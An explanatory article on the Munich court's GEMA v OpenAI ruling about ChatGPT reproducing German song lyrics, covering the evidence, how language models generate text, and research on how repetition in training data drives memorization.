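# Song lyrics reproduced by ChatGPT: the evidence in GEMA v OpenAI and what research says about memorization

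## The dispute and how a language model produces text

*GEMA v OpenAI* is a German copyright case about song lyrics that the chatbot ChatGPT reproduced in answer to simple questions. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court I (Landgericht München I, or LG München I) ruled that two of OpenAI's language models contained the lyrics of nine German songs, and that both the models and the chatbot's answers infringed copyright. Much of the case depends on whether a model, which consists of numbers, can contain a text, and on how anyone outside OpenAI could tell.

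The claimant, GEMA, is a collecting society. Composers, lyricists and music publishers entrust it with rights in their works, which it licenses for a fee on their behalf. GEMA says it has about 100,000 members. It sued two OpenAI companies. OpenAI Ireland Ltd. has run ChatGPT for users in the European Economic Area since 14 December 2023. OpenAI, LLC, in the United States, ran the service before then, from its launch on 30 November 2022, and offers the app for iPhones and iPads. The published judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), describes these roles but omits the companies' names, which GEMA gives in its own account of the suit.

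GEMA picked nine songs as test cases:

| Song | Title in English | Lyrics by |
|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos" | Breathless | Kristina Bach |
| "36 Grad" | 36 Degrees | Thomas Eckart, Inga Humpe, Peter Plate, Ulf Leo Sommer |
| "Bochum" | (a city in the Ruhr) | Herbert Grönemeyer |
| "Männer" | Men | Herbert Grönemeyer |
| "Über den Wolken" | Above the Clouds | Reinhard Mey |
| "Junge" | Boy | Jan Vetter |
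| "Es schneit" | It's Snowing | Rolf Zuckowski |
| "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei" | In the Christmas Bakery | Rolf Zuckowski |
| "Wie schön, dass du geboren bist" | How Lovely That You Were Born | Rolf Zuckowski |

The models at issue are GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which the judgment calls models 4 and 4o. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from ChatGPT in Germany on 30 April 2025, before the ruling, and presented GPT-5 that August.

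### From the first letter to the judgment

German law has a text and data mining exception, section 44b of the Copyright Act, which lets anyone copy works for automated analysis unless the rightsholder has opted out. In May 2022, before ChatGPT existed, GEMA's members changed their standard contract to let GEMA opt out for them. On 19 December 2023 GEMA wrote to the OpenAI group's parent company and pointed to the opt-out on its website. Late in 2024 the lyricists and publishers of the nine songs signed further agreements that gave GEMA exclusive rights over the use of these lyrics in AI systems and authority to sue. According to *GEMA v OpenAI*, a case summary by the law firm CMS, GEMA sent the two companies a formal warning on 6 November 2024 and filed its claim on 13 November. The court heard the parties on 29 September 2025 and gave judgment six weeks later, under file number 42 O 14139/24.

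GEMA won on most points. The court ordered both companies to stop reproducing the nine texts in their language models without GEMA's consent and, in a separate order, to stop reproducing them or making them available to the public in the chatbot's answers. Each breach can cost up to €250,000. The companies must also disclose how extensively they used the lyrics and what they earned from them. They owe damages in principle, but the amount remains open until that disclosure. The court refused their request for at least six months to comply because they had known of the infringements since the warning a year earlier and, by their own account, needed only six months to train a new model. GEMA lost its claim that ChatGPT violated the lyricists' personality rights by crediting them with altered lyrics. The court held that this right protects authors against false attribution of other people's work,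 whereas the altered texts were still adaptations of their own. The ruling is not final. *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the music site laut.de, described it as still under appeal on 31 July 2026.

GEMA ultimately wants to be paid for licences. Its lawyer Kai Welp told journalists, "The goal is not to remove anything from the ..." (Hallam, 2025, *OpenAI loses song lyrics copyright case in German court*). Even so, the order against the models themselves reaches further than an order against particular answers would. A company can block answers without changing the model, but the model would still be unlawful if it is itself an unlawful copy.

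The two sides agreed that OpenAI had trained the models on these lyrics, but disagreed about whether the models stored them. OpenAI argued that a model keeps no copy of any particular text and that its parameters reflect only relationships and patterns learned from the training data as a whole. GEMA argued that the models contained the lyrics, complete and unchanged.

### How a language model picks the next word

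A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Before a text reaches the model, software splits it into tokens and replaces each with a whole number, always the same number for the same token. For example, the invented sentence "The last ferry leaves at dawn." might become seven tokens, one for each of the six words and one for the full stop. A rarer word such as "ferryman" might need two tokens.

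The model is a neural network, a long calculation arranged in layers. It takes in the numbers for a sequence of tokens and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate to come next. These scores depend on the weights, or parameters, which are adjustable numbers that determine how strongly each part of the network affects later parts. OpenAI's models are transformers, networks that use a mechanism called attention to calculate how much each input token should count at a given point. After "The last ferry leaves at", the tokens "ferry" and "leaves" are presumably more useful than "The" for predicting what comes next. LG München I recorded that nobody yet fully understands what the individual layers do. GEMA could not simply inspect a model and point to a lyric, both for this reason and because ChatGPT users have no direct access to the weights.

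The scores, called logits, can be any numbers, positive or negative. The judgment uses "logit" for the candidate token itself, but the term normally means the token's score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. It raises the constant *e*, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Suppose only four tokens could follow "The last ferry leaves at", and their scores were 4 for "dawn", 3 for "noon", 2 for "six" and 1 for "midnight". Softmax would give "dawn" 64.4%, "noon" 23.7%, "six" 8.7% and "midnight" 3.2%. A real model assigns probabilities to many thousands of tokens, and most of those probabilities are close to zero.

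Training sets the values of the model's weights. They start out more or less random, so the first predictions are useless. The training software then has the model predict each next token in an enormous collection of text. Our seven-token sentence provides six predictions: "last" after "The", "ferry" after "The last", and so on to the full stop. After each prediction, the software computes a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token actually in the text. If "dawn" had 64.4%, the penalty is 0.44. If it had only 3.2%, the penalty is 3.44, and at 100% it would be zero. The software works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the penalty, and changes the weight slightly in that direction. In practice it does this for large batches of text at once, and repeats it a vast number of times.

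Each adjustment makes the model a little more likely to continue those exact words with "dawn", though no part of the procedure copies the sentence into a file inside the model. The same adjustment also affects what the model predicts after similar words, about trains or buses for example, which is how it can write sentences that were never in its training data. The model therefore learns general patterns and particular texts through the same adjustments to its weights. OpenAI's account of patterns and GEMA's account of stored lyrics are less opposed than they look, since a model could learn the patterns of German and also predict one song's wording with near certainty.

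In a second phase of training, the developer trains the model on selected prompts paired with example answers, and human reviewers compare different outputs for qualities such as clarity, relevance and politeness. This phase changes the weights again, and OpenAI relied on it in court to dispute GEMA's picture of the model as a fixed mathematical function. OpenAI does adjust a model after its main training, but GEMA's picture applies when the model answers a question, because answering does not change the weights.

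When a user types a question, the trained model does the same calculation as before, now without any adjustment. It produces probabilities for the next token, and something then has to choose one. That choice is decoding. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. Most chatbots leave some room for chance, and the main control is the temperature, a number by which the software divides every score before it applies softmax. For a candidate *i* with score *z*, at temperature *T*, the formula is:

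p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A low temperature widens the gaps between the candidates and a high one narrows them. For the ferry sentence:

| Next token | Score | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dawn" | 4 | 86.5% | 64.4% | 45.5% |
| "noon" | 3 | 11.7% | 23.7% | 27.6% |
| "six" | 2 | 1.6% | 8.7% | 16.7% |
| "midnight" | 1 | 0.2% | 3.2% | 10.2% |

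At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so by convention that setting means greedy decoding. At any other temperature the software samples, which means it draws a token at random in proportion to these probabilities. At temperature 1, "dawn" would come up in about 64 draws out of 100. Many systems first discard the unlikely candidates. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most probable ones. With *k* = 2, "dawn" comes up in 73% of draws, "noon" in the rest, and "midnight" never. The random numbers come from a generator with a starting value, called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same series.

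The system adds the chosen token to the end of the text, runs the whole sequence through the model again to choose the next token, and repeats this until the answer is complete. One unlucky draw, such as "noon", can change everything after it, because the model treats the drawn token as part of the text, exactly as if the user had typed it.

### The model and the chatbot

GEMA distinguished the model, which outputs a list of probabilities, from the decoding step, which turns that list into words, and from the complete system, which includes the window where users type and read. It argued that the model gives identical probabilities for identical input, and that answers vary because of a design choice that OpenAI could reverse. OpenAI replied that its technology has no decoding algorithm after the model. It added that always choosing the most likely token can impair a model, for instance by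 causing it to repeat itself in a loop, and that ChatGPT's models therefore do not work that way.

GEMA's division is the usual way to describe the mathematics. Temperature and sampling do not change the weights, and LG München I noted that developers using OpenAI's programming interface can request the probabilities before either is applied. But OpenAI also has a point, because the system must use some rule to choose tokens from those probabilities before there is any text to compare with a song.

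When online search is switched on, ChatGPT can also fetch a web page and answer from it. Lyrics in such an answer would not be evidence of what the model's weights contain, so GEMA's lawyers made sure that no search took place when they asked their questions.

### Memorization and the terms around it

A language model has memorized a text from its training data if it can reproduce that text exactly or almost exactly. It regurgitates the text when it outputs it in an answer. A model may have memorized a song without ever regurgitating it, for example because no user asks about it.

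The parties disputed these definitions in court. GEMA used the two words in roughly this way, but added that memorization means a fixation of the training data in the model, which is close to the legal conclusion it wanted. CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, a law firm's summary, likewise explains memorization as the storage of protected content in a model's parameters. OpenAI maintained that researchers use the word only for a model's ability to generate content identical to training content in response to certain inputs, which amounts to regurgitation. Under that definition, a lyric in the output would not be evidence of anything further inside the model. The court sided with GEMA and described memorization as a complete adoption of the training data in the parameters, a demanding standard given that ChatGPT's answers contained many mistakes.

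Extraction means deliberately getting a model to print training text, usually to measure what it has memorized. The method may be an elaborate attack or a plain question, but the wording must come from the model. If a user dictates a verse piece by piece and the model repeats it, this shows only that the model can follow instructions.

Hallucination is invented text presented as if it were right, which in this case means false lines inside a real song. OpenAI argued in its defence that nearly all the answers GEMA had submitted were hallucinations and therefore not regurgitations. But one chat can contain both. When GEMA's lawyers asked for "36 Grad", ChatGPT gave the chorus word for word, then made up a first verse when they asked for it.

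## How GEMA obtained the lyrics and what ChatGPT printed

GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT in plain German for the lyrics to each of the nine songs, took screenshots of the chats and submitted them to the court alongside the original lyrics. The lawyers typed a song's title but no other part of its lyrics, so any further matching words had to come from ChatGPT.

LG München I described the test among the undisputed facts, which German judgments set out before each side's allegations. OpenAI did not deny that ChatGPT had given these answers, but it disputed GEMA's view of what they proved.

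### The questions and the settings

The lawyers used five prompts for the main set of chats, similar to what someone who had forgotten the words of a song might type. They asked for a song's lyrics by title, who wrote the lyrics, and what the chorus was, then asked for the first verse and the second verse.

Some of these questions went to the ordinary chatbot running on GPT-4, and others to custom agents running on GPT-4o. A custom agent is a version of ChatGPT that a paying user sets up with standing instructions and selected functions. GEMA's lawyers told their agents to act as an expert in song lyrics, and added that the chatbot knew all the lyrics artists had written and could reproduce them correctly and completely. The judgment mentions no such instruction for the chats with GPT-4.

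TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* notes that the lawyers also switched off search in the agents to rule out lyrics fetched from the web. For GPT-4, the court recorded only that no search had taken place and did not explain how the lawyers had ensured this. The lawyers spread the chats over several accounts, which makes it less likely that one account's history or settings shaped all the results.

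The agents' instructions contained no lyrics, but they may still have affected the answers. Telling a model to act as a lyrics expert may make it less likely to refuse, and telling it to give complete texts may lead it to keep writing after it can no longer recall the real words. OpenAI argued that the role had helped to provoke the answers. Measuring the effect would require asking the same model the same questions with and without the instructions. GEMA's chats, as the court described them, do not allow that comparison because the lawyers changed the model and the instructions together.

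ChatGPT's answers also depended partly on chance, so each screenshot shows one of many answers it could have given to the same question. Developers who use OpenAI's programming interface can set the temperature, which controls this randomness, but GEMA's lawyers collected their evidence through the chatbot, where OpenAI's own settings applied. Using the chatbot was reasonable for GEMA's purposes, since it was also suing over what ordinary users could see. It is less suitable for finding out how much of a lyric the model could have produced at best.

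### The exhibits

GEMA's case rested mainly on its first three exhibits, K 1 to K 3. German lawyers label a claimant's exhibits K, for *Kläger*. K 1 contains the original lyrics, K 2 contains the screenshots, with one chat for each song, and K 3 sets the two side by side.

K 1 and K 2 also define what the court prohibited. Its orders refer to K 1 for the lyrics instead of printing them, and the order about the chatbot's answers refers to K 2 for examples of the infringement. OpenAI had objected that wording such as "in part" made the ban too vague. The court replied that OpenAI could judge other cases by comparing them with the answers in K 2.

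GEMA later submitted a second series of chats, in exhibits K 24, K 25 and K 43 to K 49, though an earlier passage of the judgment lists the series without K 43. The lawyers followed three scripts. In the first, they asked for the lyrics, and then for the author if ChatGPT had not named one. In the second, they asked for the song's guitar chords, and then for the lyrics if ChatGPT gave only the chords. In the third, they asked for the chorus and, where necessary, the first or second verse.

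Song sheets for guitarists usually print the chords above the words, so a request for chords may bring up the lyrics even if the user didn't ask for them. The lawyers' script seems to have allowed for this, since they asked for the words only when ChatGPT printed the chords alone. The judgment does not record how often ChatGPT printed the lyrics without being asked for them.

GEMA used this series to rebut OpenAI's objection that the answers were inconsistent. It argued that ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics consistently and that chance mainly affected the interchangeable remarks before and after them. OpenAI replied that GEMA's own exhibits showed the opposite.

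The court did not need to settle that argument. It used the second series to address OpenAI's argument that something counts as a copy only if people can perceive the work from it repeatedly. The court held that the law does not require this. It added that GEMA would have met the requirement anyway, because the later exhibits contained further outputs for all nine songs in response to simple prompts. The court did not describe how closely those outputs matched the originals, or whether ChatGPT again got the same lines right as in K 2. The series therefore supports the claim that ChatGPT produced the lyrics more than once in some form, but does not show whether a user who asked twice would get the same text.

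### The results song by song

All nine outputs in K 2 departed from the original somewhere. The court found that each was nevertheless recognisable, and went into detail for four of them:

| Song | Passage that matched word for word | Length | Departures from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Über den Wolken" | First verse and chorus | 14 lines, about 75 words | Invented text elsewhere in the answer |
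| "Es schneit" | Chorus, apart from punctuation | 8 lines, 34 words | Invented verses; one word of the chorus spelled in three ways |
| "36 Grad" | Chorus | 4 lines, 25 words | Invented first verse |
| "Männer" | Opening of the first verse | 4 lines, 15 words | Invented text elsewhere in the answer |
| "Atemlos", "Bochum", "Junge", "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei", "Wie schön, dass du geboren bist" | Large parts of each lyric, without a passage singled out | Not given | Altered, without details |

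The court itself counted the words for "36 Grad" and "Männer". The other two figures come from counting the passages that it quoted.

For the five songs in the last row, the court found that ChatGPT had reproduced so much of the text that it was undoubtedly recognisable. It supported this only by referring to the comparison in K 3 and to passages in OpenAI's defence and GEMA's reply. These were GEMA's best results, yet the judgment contains the least information about them, because the court was deciding whether the outputs infringed copyright and had to argue in detail only where ChatGPT had got less of the song right.

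Of the other four songs, "Über den Wolken" has the longest match. ChatGPT reproduced the entire eight-line first verse and six-line chorus. The rest of the answer contained invented text, but the court did not say where it appeared or how long it was.

For "Es schneit", ChatGPT gave the correct chorus but made up the verses. It printed the chorus three times in the same answer, and the only word that changed was "gehn", a shortened form of the German for "go", which became "gehen" the second time and "geh'n" the third. This is the only place in the judgment where a reader can see ChatGPT produce the same passage repeatedly. But the three versions are not independent. When the model reached the second chorus, the first was already part of the text it was continuing, so it could have copied its own earlier words.

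The "36 Grad" chat shows the clearest split between recall and invention. ChatGPT's first answer copied the chorus exactly, and its second gave an invented first verse. OpenAI argued that the court should assess the answers separately because they came from different prompts. Even then, the first answer would be an exact copy. The court treated the chat as a single output and held that the invented verse did not make the real chorus less recognisable.

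"Männer" has the shortest match, and it differs from the other three because the correct words came from the start of a verse. ChatGPT reproduced the verse's first four lines, 15 words in all, along with invented text. Each of the four lines begins with the title word.

The lawyers had typed the song titles, so the title words repeated in the lyrics make the matches slightly weaker evidence. Excluding those words leaves 11 of the 15 words in the "Männer" passage, 21 of the 25 in the "36 Grad" chorus and 26 of the 34 in "Es schneit", none of which were in the question. In "Über den Wolken", the title accounts for only three of about 75 words. ChatGPT also had to put the title words in the right places, so it was not simply repeating the question.

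Three of the four matches are a chorus or include one. This may be partly because choruses repeat within a song, and partly because the lawyers asked for choruses by name and never for, say, a bridge or a third verse.

### How much counted as recognisable

Under the copyright rules the court applied, part of a text is protected if it expresses the author's own creative choices, and an altered version infringes if those creative elements remain recognisable. So the court asked, for each of the four songs, whether the matching passage was original enough to count as a work in its own right. It did not require a complete lyric or any particular percentage of one.

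OpenAI disputed this for "36 Grad" and "Männer", where it saw only fragments. In the "36 Grad" chorus, the court pointed to the rhymed couplets, the repetition at the start of the lines, and the last line, which reverses the common saying that life is hard. In "Männer", it found four parallel lines that contrast outward strength with inner fragility. It concluded that both passages were protected, even though one has only 15 words. It reached the same conclusion about the chorus of "Es schneit", with its rhymes and call to come outside, and about the longer passage from "Über den Wolken".

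This test is suited to deciding on infringement, but it is a coarse measure of recall, because an answer with 15 correct words and an answer with nearly a whole song both count as recognisable. The legal result was the same for all nine songs, although the quality of the reproduction clearly varied.

Short accounts of the case tend to omit that difference. On the day of the hearing, AFP's *German music body sues OpenAI alleging copyright breaches* (2025) quoted the court as saying that ChatGPT had reproduced "large parts of the song lyrics faithfully". This matches the later findings on five songs but overstates those on the other four. Achim Förster's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* (2026), slides from a law professor's lecture, describes the outputs as identical or nearly identical and includes "Männer" among the examples. *Munich AI ruling in summary* (2025), by GEMA's Swiss counterpart SUISA, lists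 "Männer" among the songs whose complete lyrics ChatGPT could output. The judgment does not support this, since it identifies four correct lines of that song in an answer that also contained invented ones.

"Near-verbatim" is probably a fair description of the five longer reproductions, although only someone with K 3 could confirm it. It also fits the chorus of "Es schneit", where only the punctuation and the spelling of one word changed. The "36 Grad" chat and the "Männer" output as a whole are better described as partly invented answers that each contain a short exact passage.

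ChatGPT also got authorship wrong, crediting "36 Grad" to the band 2raumwohnung and "Junge" to the band Die Ärzte, which are the performers, rather than to the lyricists. Because ChatGPT had not attributed anything to the lyricists, GEMA's personality-rights claim failed for these two songs on that ground alone.

### What the public cannot check

The court chose the chats for "Männer" and "36 Grad" as examples for its judgment, but the published text does not include the full sets of exhibits, K 2 and K 3. Without them, nobody outside the case can work out what share of each lyric ChatGPT got right, or whether its errors in "Atemlos" or "Bochum" were single words, missing lines or whole invented verses. The judgment gives no match percentages for any song and no dates for the chats.

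The court also did not record which of the K 2 chats came from GPT-4 and which from the agents on GPT-4o, though its order covers all nine lyrics in both models. A reader therefore cannot tell whether the lawyers obtained every song from each model, or whether the longer reproductions came mostly from the agents with the lyrics-expert role. If GPT-4 produced several of the long ones without that role, the role can hardly have mattered much. The screenshots might show which model produced each text.

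The judgment also contains no count of the chats that the lawyers ran or discarded, although OpenAI alleged that they had tried their prompts several times. ChatGPT's answers vary by chance. If it gave a certain chorus correctly in only one chat out of ten, somebody who tried 20 times would still have about an 88% chance of getting at least one correct version to put in a screenshot. A selected screenshot is therefore good evidence that ChatGPT can produce the passage, but it cannot show how often an ordinary user would see it. The second series helps somewhat because it contains further outputs for every song, but it also lacks a count of attempts.

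The choice of songs also limits what the chats show. ChatGPT reproduced lyrics from all nine, but that does not mean it would reproduce most of GEMA's repertoire, because GEMA chose the songs and the judgment does not explain how, or whether its lawyers tried others that failed. OpenAI also accused GEMA of deliberately picking a small and minor part of its repertoire. When it filed the suit, GEMA said it aimed to prove that OpenAI systematically used its repertoire for training, but OpenAI conceded the training for these nine songs, so the chats did not have to prove that. Estimating how common such reproductions are would require a random sample of songs with every answer counted, which GEMA did not need to win a case about nine particular lyrics.

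Repeating the test would not fill all these gaps. OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4 from ChatGPT in Germany, and later answers could also differ because OpenAI had changed a model or its safeguards. Part of the case file is also confidential under secrecy orders that the court issued on 25 June and 26 September 2025. GEMA asked the court to lift the secrecy. The published text does not identify the protected material, so it is unclear whether the orders affect the exhibits.

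## Why repeated text is memorized

The Munich court, LG München I, did not examine how often the nine lyrics occurred in OpenAI's training data, but it mentioned repetition twice in its judgment. It recorded as undisputed that a model may reproduce a sequence of tokens because the training data contained it in an especially stable or recurrent form, for example on many different websites. Citing a study of models that write computer code, it also called repetition the suspected cause of memorization, but only the suspected one. Researchers have measured the effect in many models since 2022, and some have planted text in the training data to test it directly. They agree that repetition matters a great deal, but the number of copies needed for memorization varies widely between experiments.

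### What each repetition does to a prediction

The penalty that training tries to reduce is known as the loss. With p for the probability of the correct token, its formula is:

loss = −log p(token | preceding text)

Suppose the training text reads "The last ferry leaves at midnight", and the model starts with the earlier scores, which give "midnight" a probability of 3.2% and therefore a loss of 3.44.

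If training could adjust the four scores directly, the quickest way to reduce the loss would be to raise the score of the correct token in proportion to 1 − p, and lower every other score in proportion to that token's own probability. With a step size of 1, the first exposure raises the score of "midnight" from 1 to 1.97 and lowers that of "dawn" from 4 to 3.36. Repeating the step gives these results:

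| Times the model has trained on the sentence | Probability of "midnight" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2% | 3.44 |
| 1 | 12.2% | 2.10 |
| 2 | 32.5% | 1.12 |
| 3 | 55.0% | 0.60 |
| 5 | 77.4% | 0.26 |
| 10 | 90.7% | 0.10 |

After two exposures, "dawn" is still slightly ahead, at 33.2%. After the third, greedy decoding would choose "midnight". The later gains are smaller because the correction shrinks as the prediction improves.

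Real training takes much smaller steps, and each one changes weights that affect many predictions at once. Between two copies of the sentence, the model also trains on a lot of other text, some of which will pull the prediction back towards "dawn". A single exposure may therefore have little lasting effect, but repeated copies keep pushing the weights in the same direction.

A fairly small improvement in predicting each token can greatly increase the chance of reproducing a whole passage, because the probability of the passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives each of a passage's 50 tokens a probability of 90%, sampling at temperature 1 will produce the whole passage in about 0.5% of attempts. At 99% per token, it will do so in about 61% of attempts, and at 99.9%, in about 95%.

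### Text that no pattern predicts

A model can predict much of its training text from general patterns, such as grammar and common phrases. But these patterns are not enough to predict that a German chorus about 36-degree heat will go on to mention a missing fan. To lower the loss on those words, the model has to learn something about that particular text, even if the text appears only once in the training data.

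Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that the most accurate learning methods may have to memorize some of their training data. His argument concerns classifiers, which assign labels to examples, such as the name of the animal in a photograph. He counts an example's label as memorized if the classifier gives that label after training with the example but probably would not after training without it. Real datasets usually contain a few common kinds of example and a great many rare ones. A rare kind may have only one training example, and a classifier that doesn't learn from it will probably mislabel the next animal of that kind. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization research, adds that useful rare examples look statistically the same as mislabelled ones during training, so a classifier that learns from the useful ones will also learn from the mislabelled ones.

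Experiments have given the theory some support. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) describes itself as the first to test it on language tasks, and *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorized rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of features. But *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), another survey, says it is unclear how far the theory applies to more typical datasets. Applying it to song lyrics is a further stretch, because a lyric is hundreds of tokens in a fixed order rather than a single label. Feldman's argument gives a reason why training would not simply discard rare text, but it does not show that a model can recite a song after one exposure.

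Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that the models they studied rarely memorized text that occurred only once. Their largest model did reproduce a few passages that had few copies in the training data, but these were mostly easy to complete. This makes sense given the loss. Memorizing a surprising text reduces the loss more, but the text's tokens start from lower probabilities, so training has to raise them further before the model reproduces it.

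A model can memorize even surprising text from very few copies, at least in a small dataset. For *The Secret Sharer* (2018), researchers inserted a random sequence of eight words five times into about 500 MB of Wikipedia text. The best-performing model they trained memorized the sequence well enough for them to extract it, although other models that performed about as well memorized it less.

*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examined long passages that Comma, an open model, had copied from its training data without any prompt. In 18% of cases, the first 50 tokens of the passage occurred only once in that data, and in 40% they occurred at least 100 times. The 18% figure doesn't show that a model is likely to memorize text it has seen only once. Most text in a large collection is unrepeated, so single-copy passages can make up that share of the copying even if the chance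 of copying any one of them is tiny.

### Copies, model size and prompt length

Carlini and colleagues chose models whose training data is public, which let them count how often each sequence appeared in it. They mainly tested GPT-Neo, a family of four models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on The Pile, an 825 GB collection of books, web pages, computer code and other text. They selected about 500,000 sequences of up to 500 tokens, deliberately including many that were highly repeated. They gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of a sequence, used greedy decoding, and counted a success only if it produced those 50 tokens exactly.

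The success rate rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of copies, over a range from 2 to 900, so going from 5 copies to 50 adds about as many percentage points as going from 50 to 500. Model size had a similar effect, with a tenfold increase in parameters adding 19 percentage points. Longer prompts also raised the rate. The largest model completed 33% of the sequences after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450.

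To test whether larger models were simply better at guessing, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, an OpenAI model trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the sequences, against 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Most of GPT-2's correct completions were dull text such as number sequences and stock phrases. Memorization therefore accounts for most of the difference between the two models.

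The selection of sequences inflates these percentages, because repeated text is much rarer in The Pile as a whole. From a random sample, Carlini and colleagues estimated that the 6-billion-parameter model had memorized at least 1% of The Pile. GEMA told the Munich court that memorization affected at least 1% of training data. OpenAI called the reproduction of training data a "rare bug". The judgment does not give a source for GEMA's figure. It matches the estimate by Carlini and colleagues, but they studied a different developer's model and dataset.

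The pattern was less consistent in other models. T5, a Google family trained to fill in missing words, memorized far less. Its 3-billion-parameter version completed 3.5% of the sequences with 100 copies, while a GPT-Neo model of about that size completed 53.6%. T5 also memorized more of the sequences with 138 to 158 copies than of those with 159 to 196, apparently because many of the sequences with fewer copies were mostly blank space. Even a 66-billion-parameter model from the OPT family had memorized less of The Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo. OPT's developers had used a somewhat different dataset and removed duplicates, and the researchers could not tell which change was responsible. The number of copies therefore doesn't predict memorization well unless one also knows the model, the rest of the data and the kind of text.

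In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) had models with between 117 million and 1.5 billion parameters generate large amounts of text without a prompt, then searched it for 100-character sequences from the training data. The models generated a sequence with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one with a single copy. If they had reproduced the data in proportion, they would have generated it only ten times as often. Doubling the number of epochs, or passes through the whole dataset, roughly tripled the rate at which models generated training sequences at every level of repetition.

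This looks steeper than the straight line Carlini and colleagues found, but the two groups measured different things. Kandpal and colleagues measured how often a model produces a sequence without being asked for it, and a very small probability can grow a thousandfold and still be small. Carlini and colleagues measured how many sequences a model can finish when given the beginning. GEMA's test falls between the two, because its lawyers supplied a song's title but none of its other words.

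Later work has confirmed the general relationship between repetition and memorization without finding a universal threshold. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) tested whether models would output email addresses from Enron's emails, which are part of The Pile. The models output 3 of the 1,806 addresses that occurred once and 1,191 of the 4,422 that occurred at least 50 times. The rate hardly changed up to 13 occurrences and then climbed steeply.

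Repetition can also harm a model's general performance. According to *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), Hernandez and colleagues found in 2022 that performance could drop significantly when repeated text made up a substantial part of the training data, more than 3% in their experiments. A popular song makes up a far smaller share. Wei and colleagues added repeated passages amounting to 0.08% of their smaller dataset and found no loss of general ability, so a developer would probably not discover a memorized lyric through ordinary performance tests.

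### Dilution, timing and near-copies

Most early studies relied on duplicates already in the data. This makes it harder to tell whether repetition itself causes memorization, since text that people copy often may also be simpler or more formulaic. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) makes a similar criticism and controls the number of copies at six levels, though only during fine-tuning (further training of an existing model).

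Wei and colleagues tested the effect of repetition by training their own models, the Hubble suite, from the start. The models have 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of English web text. Some saw only this ordinary data, while others saw the same data with added book passages, biographies, test questions and other material. The researchers randomly assigned each of these texts to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so differences between the groups should be due to repetition.

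The larger models memorized more at the same number of copies and needed fewer copies to show an effect. But the same number of copies had less effect in the larger dataset. The effect depended on how often a text occurred relative to the rest of the data, so developers can weaken it by adding other data.

Timing also mattered. When the researchers inserted the copies only during the first quarter of training, the finished 1-billion-parameter model had not memorized them. Inserting them during the last quarter led to more memorization than spreading them throughout training. The model can evidently forget a text that stops appearing in the training data. If the developer shuffles the data, a song that appears on many websites is likely to turn up throughout training, which gives the model less chance to forget it.

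The results also depended on how memorization was measured. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller dataset, four copies of a Wikipedia passage noticeably lowered the model's loss on it, but it took 16 copies to make a difference in exact reproduction. A model can therefore have learned something about a text without being able to reproduce it exactly.

Copies of a text on the web are often not quite identical, and Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, tested whether this matters. They fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on books into which they had inserted artificial 100-token sequences, then checked how well its loss distinguished these from similar sequences it had never seen. On their scale, 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation:

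| Copies of the sequence in the data | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 |
| 10, identical | 0.90 |
| 10, about 4 tokens changed in each variant | 0.87 |
| 10, about 32 tokens changed in each variant | 0.68 |

Copies with a few changes were thus nearly as effective as identical ones. *Merlin* (2026), citing this line of research, puts a near-copy's contribution at about 0.8 of an exact copy's. These scores show that the sequences left a trace in the model, but not that the model could reproduce them. They also suggest that copies of a lyric on different sites would still reinforce one another despite different punctuation or small transcription errors.

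Most of this evidence comes from English text. A small exception is *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual model. Its developers flagged an Estonian medical document as possibly memorized and found it three times in their Estonian data and twice in a collection of texts paired with translations. The model's version was only moderately similar to the original. There is no obvious reason for the mechanism to work differently in German, though a model trained mostly on English might have weaker general patterns of German to rely on.

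### How much a model can hold

A model can memorize only a limited amount of text. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated the limit by training small transformers on random sequences of tokens. Random sequences contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only if it has memorized them. With 2,048 possible tokens, each token carries 11 bits of information and a sequence of 64 carries 704 bits. The researchers calculated how many fewer bits someone would need to write down a sequence if they had the trained model.

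The total rose as they added data and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. Other methods give different results. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits, where the lower figure comes from tests of factual knowledge, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits for small transformers learning random labels. So the 3.6 figure is better treated as a rough guide than as a constant, especially for models as large as OpenAI's.

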